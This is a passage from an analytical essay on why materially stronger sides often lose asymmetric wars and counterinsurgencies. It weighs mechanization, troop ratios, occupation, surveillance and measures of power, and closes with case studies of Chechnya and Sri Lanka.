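The 101st's approach was more dangerous for its soldiers, and more than twice as many of them died. An occupier whose voters care about casualties has a strong reason to prefer armour, even if armour prolongs the war. In this way, the limited stake that Mack describes could cause the military failure as well as the withdrawal.

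Two divisions are a small sample, and they differed in more than vehicles. The 4th's area included Tikrit, the home region of Saddam Hussein and many of his generals. The 101st's commander was David Petraeus, who later oversaw the army's new counterinsurgency manual, and Wilson had been the division's chief of plans. The 101st's success did not last. Iraqis stopped passing on information as the soldiers' departure approached, because they did not yet trust the replacements. In November 2004, with a much smaller American force in charge, insurgents overran most of the police stations in Mosul, the largest city in the 101st's old area.

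### Whether the machines are to blame

Niel Smith and Nathan Toronto published a rejoinder in 2010, *It's All the Rage: Why Mechanization Doesn't Explain COIN Outcomes* (COIN means counterinsurgency). Smith had already written about Ramadi, in western Iraq, with the commander of an American armoured brigade that fought there. Ramadi has become the critics' main example.

When that brigade arrived in 2006 with its tanks and armoured infantry carriers, insurgents controlled most of the city and were making close to 100 attacks a day. In *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment*, Van Wie, an American infantry officer, writes that the brigade used its armour to clear districts and beat off counterattacks, then moved its soldiers into twelve outposts around the city and sent more of them out on foot. Violence fell steadily over the nine-month deployment. Van Wie concludes that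 how commanders use a force matters more than what it consists of. Armour is useful while insurgents are strong, and foot patrols become more useful once the insurgents are weak enough for civilians to talk to soldiers. The deployment coincided with a revolt of local tribes against al-Qaeda, so the brigade cannot be credited with all of the fall in violence.

Two studies also found little support for the claim that mechanized troops are clumsier with civilians. Van Wie and Jacob Walden linked civilian casualties in Iraq from 2004 to 2008 to American and British units, and found that mechanized units caused fewer than units on foot. They argue that a crew behind armour has time to check a target, while exposed soldiers have to shoot back at once. Mehrl (2023), in *Rage and the Machines?*, studied deliberate killings of civilians in conflicts worldwide from 1989 to 2016. More mechanized governments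 killed neither more nor fewer civilians than others, but the rebels fighting them killed more. Mehrl suggests that armour weakens rebels and so makes them more desperate, and that its military benefit to the government roughly offsets the loss of information.

None of these studies measures who won the war, so they do not overturn Lyall and Wilson's main result, but they make it less likely that vehicles themselves are the cause. An army with many vehicles probably also trains its officers for big battles and tries hard to avoid casualties. Ramadi is evidence that a commander can override these habits. In both Ramadi and the 101st's area, soldiers lived among the population and protected the people who talked to them.

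### How many soldiers it takes

Protecting everyone who might talk takes a lot of soldiers. James Quinlivan, a RAND mathematician, argued in 1995 that difficult operations such as Malaya and Northern Ireland had needed about 20 members of the security forces for every 1,000 inhabitants. At that ratio, Iraq, with about 25 million people in 2003, would have needed 500,000, roughly three times the invading coalition's force.

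The rule spread widely, but it has not held up well. Jeffrey Friedman tested it in 2011 on 171 campaigns since the First World War. Governments with more troops per inhabitant in the contested area did somewhat better, but he found no support for a threshold at 20 or anywhere else. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency III* (2016), a review of such studies, reports that researchers broadly agree that larger forces go with more success, but still disagree about whether the connection matters much.

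In northern Iraq, the ratio of troops to inhabitants was a poor guide to the number of attacks. The 101st Airborne Division had about 3 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants, and the task force that included the 4th Infantry Division had about 10. Both were far below Quinlivan's figure, and the 101st's area had far fewer attacks. This fits Deitchman's equation, in which information can make up for fewer troops.

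Extra troops can also leave an occupier with less information. *Approaches to Modeling Insurgency* (Kott and Skarin, 2016) describes the debate over the 2007 "surge" of American troops into Iraq. Most participants probably agreed that more soldiers could protect more people, but could also increase anger at the occupation and let the Iraqi government put off improving its own forces. They disagreed about which effect was larger. President George W. Bush sent the troops, and the insurgency had shrunk considerably by mid-2008, but people still disagree about whether the surge was the reason.

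Successful interventions are hard to learn from because of a selection effect. According to Good Authority's *coin and selection effects*, an introduction to studies of Kenya, Vietnam and El Salvador, foreign powers do well where they have local allies who can gather good intelligence and help build institutions, but these places need foreign help least. A country without such allies may attract an intervention for that reason, and the intervention then fails.

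### Occupations that worked

Some occupations have gone well without a war against insurgents. In *Occupational Hazards* (2004), David Edelstein examined about two dozen military occupations since 1815, excluding colonies by counting only cases in which the occupier meant to leave eventually. He judged about seven successful, including the American occupations of Japan and western Germany after 1945.

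Edelstein thinks occupiers face a dilemma, because rebuilding a defeated country takes years, and every year the population becomes more resentful and the occupier's own public more impatient. An occupation survives only if both sides have a reason to put up with it. The usual reason is a threat from a third country that frightens the occupied population more than the occupier does. West Germans and Japanese feared the Soviet Union, and American troops protected them from it. It also helps if people accept that their country is too badly damaged to manage alone, and if they believe the occupier's promise to leave. In 2003, most Iraqis saw no enemy they shared with the Americans, and many thought the Americans were after their oil.

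Most of the successful occupations date from the few years after 1945 and had the same main occupier and rival, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to seven. Germany and Japan also had disciplined bureaucracies that kept working under new orders, and hardly anyone in either country took up arms after the surrender. The absence of an insurgency could have caused the success as much as it resulted from the Soviet threat.

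### Conquests that paid

Peter Liberman disputes the claim that conquerors cannot profit from occupying modern nations. In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), he studied what conquerors extracted from industrial societies in the twentieth century, including Germany's occupation of western Europe, Japan's empire in Korea and Taiwan, and Soviet rule in eastern Europe. He found that a ruthless conqueror could take a great deal, often with little effort. By 1943 Germany was taking more than a third of France's national income. In 1942 it had only about 3,000 of its own police in the occupied zone, because the French police did most of the policing.

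The argument is that each person has little to gain from resisting. Someone who joins an underground group risks torture and the lives of relatives, but barely changes the outcome of the war, so most people would prefer that somebody else resist. A conqueror therefore only has to frighten or pay enough individuals, and can leave the rest of the work to the existing government, employers and courts. Modern societies are easier to exploit than poor rural ones because they produce more than their people need to survive, and because workers who live on wages and ration cards cannot retreat into the hills.

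Such societies also keep records that an occupier of a peasant country lacks. The Netherlands had excellent population registers, and in 1941 the German occupiers introduced an identity card that was very hard to forge. Both made it much easier to find Dutch Jews, about three-quarters of whom the Germans murdered. In March 1943, a Dutch resistance group set fire to Amsterdam's registry to destroy the records.

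Open defiance by a whole population can fail as well. When France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main coal district, in January 1923, workers and officials refused to cooperate and the German government paid them to stay idle. The payments helped destroy the currency. The government called off the resistance in September, and the occupiers then got the coal.

Liberman's cases and the lost counterinsurgencies differ in what the occupier wanted. Germany wanted French goods, and clerks and factory managers who obeyed out of fear could deliver them as well as willing ones. The United States wanted Iraqis to build a stable government that would last after it left, and grudging obedience was not enough for that. Liberman's conquerors also benefited from looking permanent. French resistance grew in 1943, when Germany began conscripting young men for labour and its defeat began to seem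 likely. Outside armies ended the German and Japanese occupations, so nobody knows how long they could have lasted or what they would have cost.

The German occupation of France is a serious problem for any claim that occupation always costs too much. It is a less serious problem for the argument about identification, since the French state identified people for the Germans. Where the Germans ruled with little local administration and treated the population as disposable, as in large parts of the Soviet Union, they faced large partisan armies.

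### Drones, phones and artificial intelligence

An occupier today can watch a city from the air for days, record everyone's phone calls and recognize faces at checkpoints. If technology can replace informers, the main obstacle to occupation described in this section disappears.

Some evidence suggests that surveillance makes a hostile population easier to control. Anita Gohdes analysed records of killings by the Syrian government and reported in 2020 that a larger share targeted particular people in areas with better internet access. The government seems to have needed less random violence where it could monitor communications. In Xinjiang, in western China, police use a system that combines data from phones, cameras and checkpoints and flags people for investigation. The Chinese government has reported no terrorist attacks there for years. But it also sent large numbers of police to the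 region and detained a large part of its Muslim population, so it is impossible to tell how much the software contributed. In 2020, Human Rights Watch examined a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from one prefecture and found that the system had flagged most of them for lawful behaviour.

False alarms like these are hard to avoid when insurgents are rare. Take an invented city of 2 million people and a system that flags 90 percent of insurgents and only 1 percent of everyone else.

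| Insurgents in the city | Insurgents flagged | Others flagged | Share of flagged people who are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 27,000 | 19,700 | 42% |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 19,980 | 92% |

As in Deitchman's model, an insurgency is hardest to find when it is small. If an occupier uses a system to list suspected insurgents and arrests everyone on the list, it is again punishing people nearly at random. Checking each name first requires the local knowledge that the system was supposed to replace.

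Israel's war in Gaza after October 2023 came close to the first row. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in 2024 that an AI system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Its sources said officers knew that about one in ten of these markings was wrong, and often spent only seconds checking a target before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence. Long surveillance from the air can also misidentify targets. In August 2021, American drones followed a white car around Kabul for about eight hours before a missile destroyed it. The strike killed the driver, who worked for an aid organization, and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

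The weaker side has phones and drones too. After Russia invaded in 2022, its troops searched people's phones in occupied parts of Ukraine, while residents used theirs to report Russian positions through a government chatbot. On New Year's Day 2023 a Ukrainian strike killed at least 89 Russian soldiers in a building in Makiivka, and the Russian defence ministry said that their use of mobile phones had revealed their location. The weaker side can also capture the stronger side's records. In 2021 the Taliban captured American devices for reading fingerprints and irises, and took over much of the Afghan state that had used them.

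Cheap surveillance probably makes it easier to find a particular person, especially for a state that already controls the territory and its telephone network. It does less to stop new people from joining the fight. In January 2025, fifteen months into the war in Gaza, one of the most closely surveilled wars in history, US Secretary of State Antony Blinken said that Hamas had recruited almost as many fighters as it had lost.

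## The view that power decides most conflicts after all

Countries that face a much stronger opponent often give in without a war. In the autumn of 1939 the Soviet Union demanded military bases in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, and a base and some territory from Finland. The three Baltic states agreed within weeks. Finland refused, fought through the winter and then had to give up about a tenth of its land. The Soviet Union prevailed in all four cases, but a list of wars includes only the one with Finland.

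People who think power decides most conflicts have several reasons to distrust the record of asymmetric wars. These wars are an unusual sample of all conflicts, and researchers often measure power badly. Many apparently weak sides also had strong sponsors and usually made only limited gains.

### Disputes that never become wars

Suppose that in 80 of 100 hypothetical disputes between a strong side and a weak one, the weak side expects to lose and concedes. The other 20 become wars, and the weak side wins 6. That is 30 percent of the wars, about the same as in Arreguín-Toft's data, but only 6 percent of the disputes.

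The theory behind this example treats war as a failure of bargaining. Suppose two states are quarrelling over territory worth 100 units, each would lose 5 units by fighting, and both know that the strong side has a 90 percent chance of winning. The strong side can expect 85 from fighting (90 minus 5) and the weak side 5 (10 minus 5). Both do better with any deal that gives the strong side between 85 and 95, so they settle, and power has decided the result without a war. But if the weak side thinks it has a 30 percent chance of winning, it expects 25 from fighting and will concede no more than 75. The strong side still wants at least 85, so no deal satisfies both and they fight.

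On this theory, wars break out when the weak side is more confident than its visible strength justifies. Erik Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that governments settle once they know enough about each other's ability and willingness to fight, so war requires some uncertainty about one or the other. He concluded that, unless researchers know more than the governments did, most of what they can measure is information the two sides had already taken into account.

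The weak sides that fight may also be unusually determined. *Revenge of the Experts*, from the University of California research institute IGCC, reports that crises turned into conflict about 70 percent of the time when one side saw its survival at stake, and about 37 percent of the time when less was at stake. A list of wars would therefore overrepresent sides with the kind of resolve that Mack describes.

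But confidence can be mistaken. Lindley and Schildkraut suggest estimating how often governments misjudge their chances by assuming that states start wars intending to win, and treating a loss by the state that started the war as a sign of miscalculation. This probably overstates the errors, since a government may knowingly take a bad gamble if peace looks worse. Still, if many weak sides fight out of misplaced confidence, the wars are less biased in their favour than the theory first implies.

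The size of the bias also depends on what happens in the disputes that stay peaceful, because strong states sometimes drop their demands. If *c* is the proportion of peaceful disputes in which the strong side backs down, the weak side's share of all successes in the example is

$$0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.8c = 0.06 + 0.8c$$

If strong sides back down in 10 percent of the peaceful disputes, the weak side succeeds in 14 percent of all disputes. If they back down in 30 percent, it succeeds in 30 percent of all disputes, which is the same as its success rate in wars.

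Weak states also have a reason to refuse demands they could tolerate. Todd Sechser argued in *Goliath's Curse* (2010) that a very strong state cannot easily convince a weak one that it will stop at its first demand. After placing garrisons in the Baltic states, the Soviet Union went on to occupy all three in June 1940 and annex them that August, while Finland stayed independent. Selection very likely makes weak sides look more successful than they are, but nobody has a complete count of the disputes, so the size of the distortion is a guess.

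### Omdurman and Tasmania

On 2 September 1898, about 50,000 soldiers of the Mahdist state in Sudan attacked an Anglo-Egyptian army half that size outside their capital, Omdurman. Artillery, machine guns and modern rifles killed more than 10,000 of them in a morning, while about 50 Anglo-Egyptian soldiers died. The Mahdists had some reason for confidence. They had destroyed an Egyptian army under a British commander in 1883 and captured Khartoum in 1885, but they had not fought an army with this much firepower.

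King Prempeh I of Asante, in what is now Ghana, judged his chances differently. The British had burned his capital in 1874, and when another British expedition arrived in January 1896, he ordered his people not to resist. The British exiled him and took over his kingdom without a battle. British power decided both cases, but histories of war include only the one in Sudan.

Lyall and Wilson's data may omit some of the most complete victories, either because the wars left too few records or because they had fewer than 1,000 battle deaths. A small people may not have enough fighters for a war against them to reach that minimum.

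In Tasmania, for example, small bands of Aboriginal people raided the farms of British settlers from the mid-1820s and disappeared into country they knew far better. In 1830 the colonial governor sent more than 2,000 soldiers, convicts and settlers across the island in a long line to drive them out. The line advanced for weeks and captured two people. At that point the war looked like a typical failure by a strong side that could not find its enemy.

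The bands could not replace their dead, though, and the settlers kept arriving. By the mid-1830s the colonial authorities had moved nearly all the remaining Aboriginal people, about 200, to an island in Bass Strait, where most soon died. Several thousand had lived in Tasmania when the British arrived in 1803. Disease caused many of the deaths, and today's Aboriginal Tasmanians descend from a small number of survivors. Historians estimate that the fighting killed a little over 200 settlers and perhaps 600 to 900 Aboriginal people, so a war that nearly destroyed a whole people could fall below the 1,000-death threshold.

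Adding such cases would strengthen the power view for the nineteenth century but make the twentieth century harder to explain, because strong states kept their material advantage while their win rate fell. If governments won 80 percent of the 105 insurgencies that Lyall and Wilson recorded before 1900, adding 50 annihilations would raise their win rate to about 86 percent.

### Measuring power better

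Some upsets may only look like upsets because researchers judged the wrong side to be stronger. Michael Beckley argues in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that the usual indicators add up a country's resources without subtracting what it needs to feed, police and protect its own people. A poor country with a huge population can have a large economy and still have little to spare for a war. Beckley instead multiplies gross domestic product (GDP) by GDP per person, to account for both size and efficiency. He found that this index predicted the results of great powers' wars and disputes over the past 200 years more accurately than the usual indicators did.

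*The Balance of Power and War*, an online textbook chapter, describes a related measure called surplus domestic product. It is a country's GDP minus the minimum needed to keep its population alive.

The choice of measure can change which side ranks as stronger. One country might have 100 million people who each produce $1,500 a year, and another 20 million people who each produce $6,000. Both have 1 percent of their people in the military, and keeping someone alive costs $1,000 a year.

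| Measure | Large, poor country | Small, rich country | Which is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population × armed forces, halved for the larger side | 50 | 4 | Large country, 12.5 to 1 |
| GDP | $150 billion | $120 billion | Large country, 1.25 to 1 |
| Surplus domestic product | $50 billion | $100 billion | Small country, 2 to 1 |
| GDP × GDP per person | 225 | 720 | Small country, 3.2 to 1 |

A war between them would be asymmetric under Arreguín-Toft's rule, in the first row, and a victory for the small country would count as an upset, even though the small country was the favourite by Beckley's index.

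The Six-Day War of 1967 was a real case of this kind. Israel had less than a tenth of Egypt's population but produced roughly five times as much per person. Its economy was less than half the size of Egypt's, yet Israel was about twice as strong by Beckley's index.

The index is still crude. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that in 1850 China's economy was about four times the size of Britain's, and its output per person was about a quarter of Britain's. The index therefore rates the two countries as equal, although Britain had easily won the First Opium War eight years earlier. The index does better than GDP alone, which would have made China a strong favourite, but it still falls far short of predicting such a one-sided result.

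Better measurement also makes the famous guerrilla wars harder to explain. The United States had about ten times North Vietnam's population. If it also produced fifteen times as much per person, its advantage on Beckley's index was 10 × 15², or 2,250 to 1, compared with 49 to 1 on Arreguín-Toft's measure. Beckley's argument can reclassify some wars between states, but it doesn't explain Vietnam or Afghanistan.

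*Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel, 2019) tested the standard measure of relative power, the capability ratio. This is one state's CINC score divided by the sum of both states' scores, so a state with 0.08 facing one with 0.02 has a ratio of 0.8. The ratio did barely better than random guessing at predicting the outcomes of militarized disputes, which range from threats and shows of force to full wars.

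They then used machine learning to build a better measure from the same data. CINC weights its six quantities equally in every period, although steel production presumably mattered more in 1914 than in 1814. Carroll and Kenkel instead used algorithms to find the combination that best predicted past outcomes. They tested the algorithms on disputes held back from the training data, so that an algorithm could not do well by memorizing the answers. The resulting Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score estimates each state's chance of winning a dispute and the chance of a stalemate.

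Carroll and Kenkel report that the DOE score predicts outcomes an order of magnitude better than the capability ratio. When they repeated 18 studies that had used the ratio to control for power, replacing it with the DOE score usually improved the fit. Since both measures use the same data, much of the ratio's failure comes from its formula, not from material power being irrelevant.

A tenfold improvement is less impressive when the starting point is little better than guessing. If the capability ratio removed 2 percent of the error from guessing, for example, a score ten times better would remove only 20 percent. Most of the disputes were also far smaller than wars, and all were between states, so the score does not measure how well power predicts the outcome of an insurgency.

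*Deficiency of Disparity*, from a Marine Corps University journal, is more sceptical of broad indicators, arguing that CINC and GDP are poor predictors of how particular wars turn out, including the Russo-Japanese War and the wars in Afghanistan and Ukraine. It points instead to readiness, doctrine, geopolitical constraints and the ability to project power far from home. In 1904, for instance, Russia had to supply its army in Manchuria along a mostly single-track railway across Siberia.

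Researchers can add distance to a measure of power. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) criticizes research on the causes of disputes for overlooking the loss-of-strength gradient, the decline in a state's power as it operates farther from home. The evidence on whether distance affects the outcomes of wars is mixed. Lyall and Wilson found weak signs that distance hurt governments fighting insurgents before 1918, and no detectable effect afterwards.

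Researchers can look up population, wealth and distance before a war, but doctrine and readiness are much harder to judge in advance. A researcher who adds these last two to the measure of power after seeing who won can make power explain any result.

### Weak sides with strong sponsors

Foreign help can make insurgents much stronger than their own resources would. Jeffrey Record, an American defence scholar, argued in *Beating Goliath* (2007) that insurgents rarely defeat a determined and capable opponent without it, whatever their will or strategy. He used the American Revolution as an example. At Yorktown in 1781, thousands of French soldiers fought beside the Americans while a French fleet kept the British from rescuing their trapped army.

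Lyall and Wilson gave each insurgency one point for military or economic aid and one for sanctuary in a neighbouring country. They estimate that, from 1918 to 2005, a government's chance of winning was 87 percent lower when rebels had both than when they had neither, with a 95 percent interval from 52 to 119 percent. A government with a 40 percent chance against rebels with neither would have about a 5 percent chance against rebels with both. External support had a larger estimated effect in this period than either mechanization or foreign occupation. For the period since 1945, the estimated reduction is smaller, at 68 percent.

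This does not independently confirm Record's argument, because Lyall and Wilson took some of their data on support from his book. The score also does not measure how much aid the rebels received, and leaves out foreign help to the government, which Sullivan's model included.

Losing a sponsor seems to be especially damaging. In RAND's *How Insurgencies End* (2010), Ben Connable and Martin Libicki found that insurgents with a state sponsor won about twice as often as they lost, counting only wars with a clear winner. Insurgents whose sponsor had abandoned them lost about four times as often as they won. Yugoslavia closed its border to Greece's communist rebels in July 1949, and they were beaten within months. But the Greek army had also improved greatly with American help. Sponsors may also tend to abandon movements that are already failing and back ones that look likely to win.

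Even if external support is decisive, the side with more resources can still lose after aid is counted, because aid usually leaves a large gap. In the earlier model of endurance, the weak side fights in the open with means of 80 and loses 20 a year, so it collapses in the fourth year, a year before the strong side would have given up. If a sponsor replaces 5 of those 20 units each year, the weak side can last more than five years, and the strong side leaves first. The aid totals only 25 units, so the strong side still has far more means. Aid works here by letting the weak side hold out longer, which fits Mack's theory at least as well as it fits the power view.

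### What weak sides win

When a weak side defeats a foreign power, it usually gains little beyond that power's departure, because it cannot invade in return. The weak side also suffers most of the battle deaths, 81 percent in Sullivan's data.

On this view, great power may not get a state what it wants from a war, but it limits how badly the war can go for that state. After the Vietnam War ended in 1975, the United States was still one of the two most powerful countries in the world, while Vietnam had lost a large part of a generation.

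The argument is weaker for governments fighting at home, which have nowhere to withdraw to. Lyall and Wilson count both Britain's departure from Aden in 1967 and the Chinese Nationalists' defeat by the communists in 1945–49 as losses, although Britain lost a colony and a base and the Nationalists lost all of mainland China.

It also risks changing the question. The Vietnamese communists and the Algerian rebels each fought to make a foreign power leave, and both succeeded. A researcher who calls that a minor success because the stronger side was still safe is no longer judging success by what each side wanted. High losses show how much a stronger side can hurt its opponent, but Mack and Sullivan both already accept that it can.

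### Studies that found no effect of power

In Sullivan's 2007 study, major powers with a larger advantage in material power were not more likely to succeed. This is limited evidence against the power view, because all the interveners in her sample were major powers fighting weaker opponents, and a strong effect can be hard to detect in such a narrow sample.

Suppose that a side's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' combined power. It then wins half the time at equal strength, 80 percent of the time with four times its opponent's power, 95 percent with twenty times, and 98 percent with fifty times. A researcher who compared 61 wars at 20 to 1 with 61 wars at 50 to 1 would expect the stronger side to win about 58 in the first group and 60 in the second. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance, even though power decides nearly every war in both groups.

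If the rule in the same example were true, the major powers should have won at least 95 percent of their wars, but in Sullivan's data they failed in 39 percent. The narrow sample can explain why extra power made no visible difference, but not why states with so much power failed so often.

Her later data on almost 2,000 disputes are a better test because they include many more evenly matched opponents. In these data she found that strength was linked to success in brute-force aims, which is good evidence for the power view, but coercive aims remain a serious exception.

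Lyall and Wilson found that power, measured by the government's CINC score, helped governments defeat insurgents before 1918 but had no statistically significant effect afterwards. In the table, a positive estimate means that stronger states won more often, and the standard error shows how uncertain the estimate is.

| Wars | Estimated effect of power | Standard error | Statistically significant at 5 percent |
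|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1917 | 0.57 | 0.22 | Yes |
| 1918–2005 | 0.16 | 0.12 | No |
| 1945–2005, controlling for armoured vehicles | 0.20 | 0.15 | No |
| 1945–2005, controlling for helicopters | 0.38 | 0.17 | Yes |

The later estimates are all positive, and one is significant. The first two rows differ by 0.41, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.25 if the two groups of wars are independent. If power mattered equally in both periods, a gap that large would still appear about one time in ten. So these figures suggest that power came to matter less, but do not show that it stopped mattering.

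CINC does not cover rebels, so a state gets the same score whether it faces 500 of them or 50,000 with a foreign sponsor. If strong states tend to fight larger insurgencies, perhaps because weak governments collapse before an insurgency can grow, the comparison will understate the benefit of power. The opposite bias is also possible, because a strong state may deter all but the most capable rebels.

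### How well power predicts the winner

In several studies, RAND researchers have counted how insurgencies ended. The governments were usually much stronger than the rebels at the start, so the counts give a rough idea of how often the stronger side wins.

| Study | Insurgencies | Government won | Insurgents won | No clear winner yet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *How Insurgencies End* (2010) | 89 | 28 | 26 | 19 mixed, 16 unfinished |
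| *Victory Has a Thousand Fathers* (2010) | 30 | 8 | 22 | – |
| *Paths to Victory* (2013), main cases | 59 | 28 | 31 | – |

Among wars with a winner, governments won 52 percent in the first study, 27 percent in the second and 47 percent in the third. Christopher Paul and his colleagues wrote both later studies, so their method alone cannot explain the gap between them. The 2010 study covered only completed insurgencies from 1978 to 2008. The 2013 study went back to the Second World War and left some wars out of its main comparison, including colonial wars that the government had almost no chance of winning. By any of these counts, the stronger side had little or no advantage in these wars.

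The stronger side's advantage is much larger in some kinds of conflict than in others. The stronger side won more than 70 percent of the wars since 1800 that Arreguín-Toft studied and an even higher share of the wars for territory that Sullivan studied, but it won less than half of the interventions meant to change another government's policy.

Forecasting research has so far added little on this question, because most of it predicts whether violence will break out or how many people it will kill, rather than who will win. The work IGCC describes is of this kind, and it recommends judging each side's resolve by its past actions, because leaders have reasons to exaggerate how far they will go. The same advice would probably help in forecasting winners, since resolve is the main thing that measures of material power leave out.

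Power also predicts the outcome of a dispute better before a war starts than after. In the example of 100 disputes, a bet on the strong side at the outset is right 94 times. Once a war has begun, the same bet is right only 70 percent of the time, although neither side's strength has changed. A weak side that chooses to fight may be wrong about its chances, as the Mahdists were, but its choice is still some evidence of strength or determination that others had not taken into account.

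## Four wars that test the explanations

Many lost wars fit several explanations at once. Resolve, strategy, war aims and occupation costs all predict failure when a foreign army tries to keep an unpopular government in power against determined guerrillas, so the result cannot show which factors mattered. Four recent wars are better tests because the explanations predict different results for them.

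| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Resolve | The side with more at stake outlasts the other, if it can survive long enough |
| Strategy | The strong side wins quickly if both sides fight directly or both fight indirectly, and otherwise loses slowly |
| War aims | The strong side usually succeeds in taking land or removing a regime, and usually fails to make people comply |
| Occupation costs | The strong side can conquer a hostile country but cannot afford to hold it unless local people identify its enemies |
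| Power | The side with more resources wins, counting what sponsors provide |

### Chechnya, 1994–1996 and 1999–2009

Chechnya, a mostly Muslim republic of about a million people in the North Caucasus, declared independence from Russia in 1991. In 1994 Russia had about 148 million people and 1.7 million under arms. Russia estimated that the Chechens had at most 15,000 fighters. By Arreguín-Toft's measure, Russia was more than 8,000 times as strong, a far bigger gap than in Vietnam.

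The Russian soldiers who entered Grozny, the Chechen capital, in December 1994 were confident that the sight of tanks would make the rebels back down (Oliker, 2001, *Russia's Chechen Wars 1994-2000*), although the rebels had destroyed tanks belonging to pro-Russian Chechens in the same city weeks before. Russia suffered heavy losses on New Year's Eve, built up its force to 30,000 by February and controlled the city by early March. Its soldiers checked men's shoulders for bruises and their arms for singed hair, but never found a reliable way to tell rebels from civilians.

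The Chechen rebels cared less about holding ground than about making it unbearable for Russia to stay. In June 1995 about 200 of them took hostages at a hospital in the Russian town of Budennovsk. About 150 civilians died, and Russia negotiated and let the fighters go home. In August 1996 several hundred fighters attacked Grozny. They had handed out leaflets telling residents to stock up on food and water, but the Russian garrison was still unprepared. About 500 Russian soldiers died and 1,400 were wounded or missing before the two sides agreed to a ceasefire on 22 August. The Russian army left soon after.

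This outcome fits the explanations based on resolve and occupation costs. It contradicts the power view. It also contradicts Arreguín-Toft's theory as he applied it, because he listed the war as one in which both sides used the same approach.

Three years later Russia tried again and won. It sent about 80,000 troops in the autumn of 1999, more than three times as many as in December 1994, and took Grozny in February 2000. It declared its operation in Chechnya over in April 2009. Russia's aim both times was to keep Chechnya in the federation, and its economy was no larger in 1999 than in 1994, so neither its aim nor its national wealth can explain the different results. But Russia's stake, methods and local allies all changed.

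Russia's stake in Chechnya grew before the second war. In August 1999 Chechen commanders led a raid into the neighbouring Russian republic of Dagestan, and in September bombs in apartment buildings killed more than 300 people. The government blamed warlords based in Chechnya, a claim that The Moscow Times describes as still in question. Many Russians now saw Chechnya as a threat to their safety. Boris Yeltsin, president during both invasions, had called the first war the worst mistake of his presidency, but his new prime minister, Vladimir Putin, built his popularity on the second.

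Russian methods improved, but less than the result suggests. Oliker credits the army with a single chain of command, better supplies and a slower advance behind heavy artillery, which protected soldiers but harmed civilians and destroyed buildings. Strict control of the press also helped the government keep public support. But the generals had concluded from the first war that they could avoid fighting in cities. They expected bombardment to drive the rebels out of Grozny, and most of their soldiers again had no training for the urban combat that followed.

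The local allies probably made the most difference after the conquest. Akhmad Kadyrov, the chief mufti, had supported the rebels in the first war and changed sides in 1999. Russia put him in charge of Chechnya the following year. He was assassinated in 2004, and his son Ramzan later took over. Many former rebels joined the pro-Russian forces. A Russian analyst told The Moscow Times that two battalions of loyalist Chechens, Vostok and Zapad, were effective at hunting down insurgents.

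Lyall (2010), in *Are Coethnics More Effective Counterinsurgents?*, compared insurgent attacks after village searches by pro-Russian Chechens with attacks after similar searches by Russians alone. Attacks fell by about 40 percent after the Chechen searches relative to the Russian ones. He suggests that Chechen soldiers could identify insurgents through relatives and neighbours, and that villagers took their threats more seriously. Since both kinds of search took place in the same war, a change in Russia's stake cannot explain the gap. Russia probably stayed because its stake was higher, and its Chechen allies probably made staying easier.

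By 2014 the violence had fallen considerably. Meakins (2017), in *The Other Side of the COIN*, cites 525 people killed or wounded in armed conflict across the whole North Caucasus that year, and about half as many in 2015. He considers Chechnya a successful counterinsurgency. An essay in Military Strategy Magazine does too, and attributes the success to force against the rebels combined with alliances with local elites. But some estimates of civilian deaths in the two wars go as high as 200,000. Russia also kept the territory partly by giving Ramzan Kadyrov large subsidies and letting him run Chechnya as he liked, which gave his family much of the power that independence would have brought.

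Oliker's forecast is useful because she wrote it before anyone knew the result. She thought Russia could probably succeed with enough time and determination, but only by destroying the region, occupying it with great loss of life, or both. The Chechens were counting on Russia to decide that this was not worth it, as it had in 1996.

### Sri Lanka, 1983–2009

In 1969 Henry Kissinger, the American diplomat, wrote that guerrillas win if they do not lose. The Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam, or Tamil Tigers, fought for an independent state for Sri Lanka's Tamil minority in the north and east of the island. They avoided losing for a quarter of a century and then were completely defeated. Their resolve is hard to doubt, since their fighters carried cyanide capsules to avoid capture and their suicide bombers assassinated a Sri Lankan president and a former Indian prime minister.

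Kissinger's rule fits India's war with the Tigers. Indian troops arrived in 1987 to enforce a peace agreement, ended up fighting the Tigers, lost about 1,200 men and left in 1990. India was far stronger than Sri Lanka, but it could withdraw. Sri Lanka's government was fighting for part of its own country, so the Tigers could not make it leave by waiting. The government's war with the Tigers fits Mack's exception for wars that are total for both sides. For such wars, his theory gives no reason to expect either side to outlast the other, so something else has to explain who won.

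Power is a strong candidate explanation because the balance shifted sharply just before the war ended. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, more and more countries banned the Tigers as terrorists after the attacks of September 2001, which cut their funding from abroad. In 2004 their eastern commander, known as Colonel Karuna, broke away with several thousand fighters. Mahinda Rajapaksa won the presidency in 2005 on a promise to put military force first, and the army roughly doubled to 200,000. If the Tigers shrank from 25,000 fighters to 15,000, as some estimates suggest, the army's numerical advantage grew from 4 to 1 to about 13 to 1. The navy expanded from 39 patrol boats to 130, which helped it cut the Tigers' sea supply line.

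In the earlier model of endurance, the Tigers' stake stayed as high as ever, but their means ran out. A group can hold out only while it can replace its fighters and weapons.

Hardly anyone predicted this. In January 2006 the Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, forecast a long stalemate if the war resumed. It expected Sri Lanka's forces to grow by 8 percent a year, but by one count they grew by about 38 percent. The forecast was wrong mainly because it underestimated how much power the government would build up. Experts who thought the war unwinnable were likewise extrapolating from the army as it was before it expanded.

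The Tigers had also stopped fighting mainly as guerrillas. They governed a large territory, with their own courts and police, and tried to hold it. *How Sri Lanka Won the War Against the Tamil Tigers*, published by Facts and Details, includes an account by a reporter for The Times of how the two sides swapped roles, with the army moving through the jungle in small groups while the Tigers fought a conventional campaign to defend their land.

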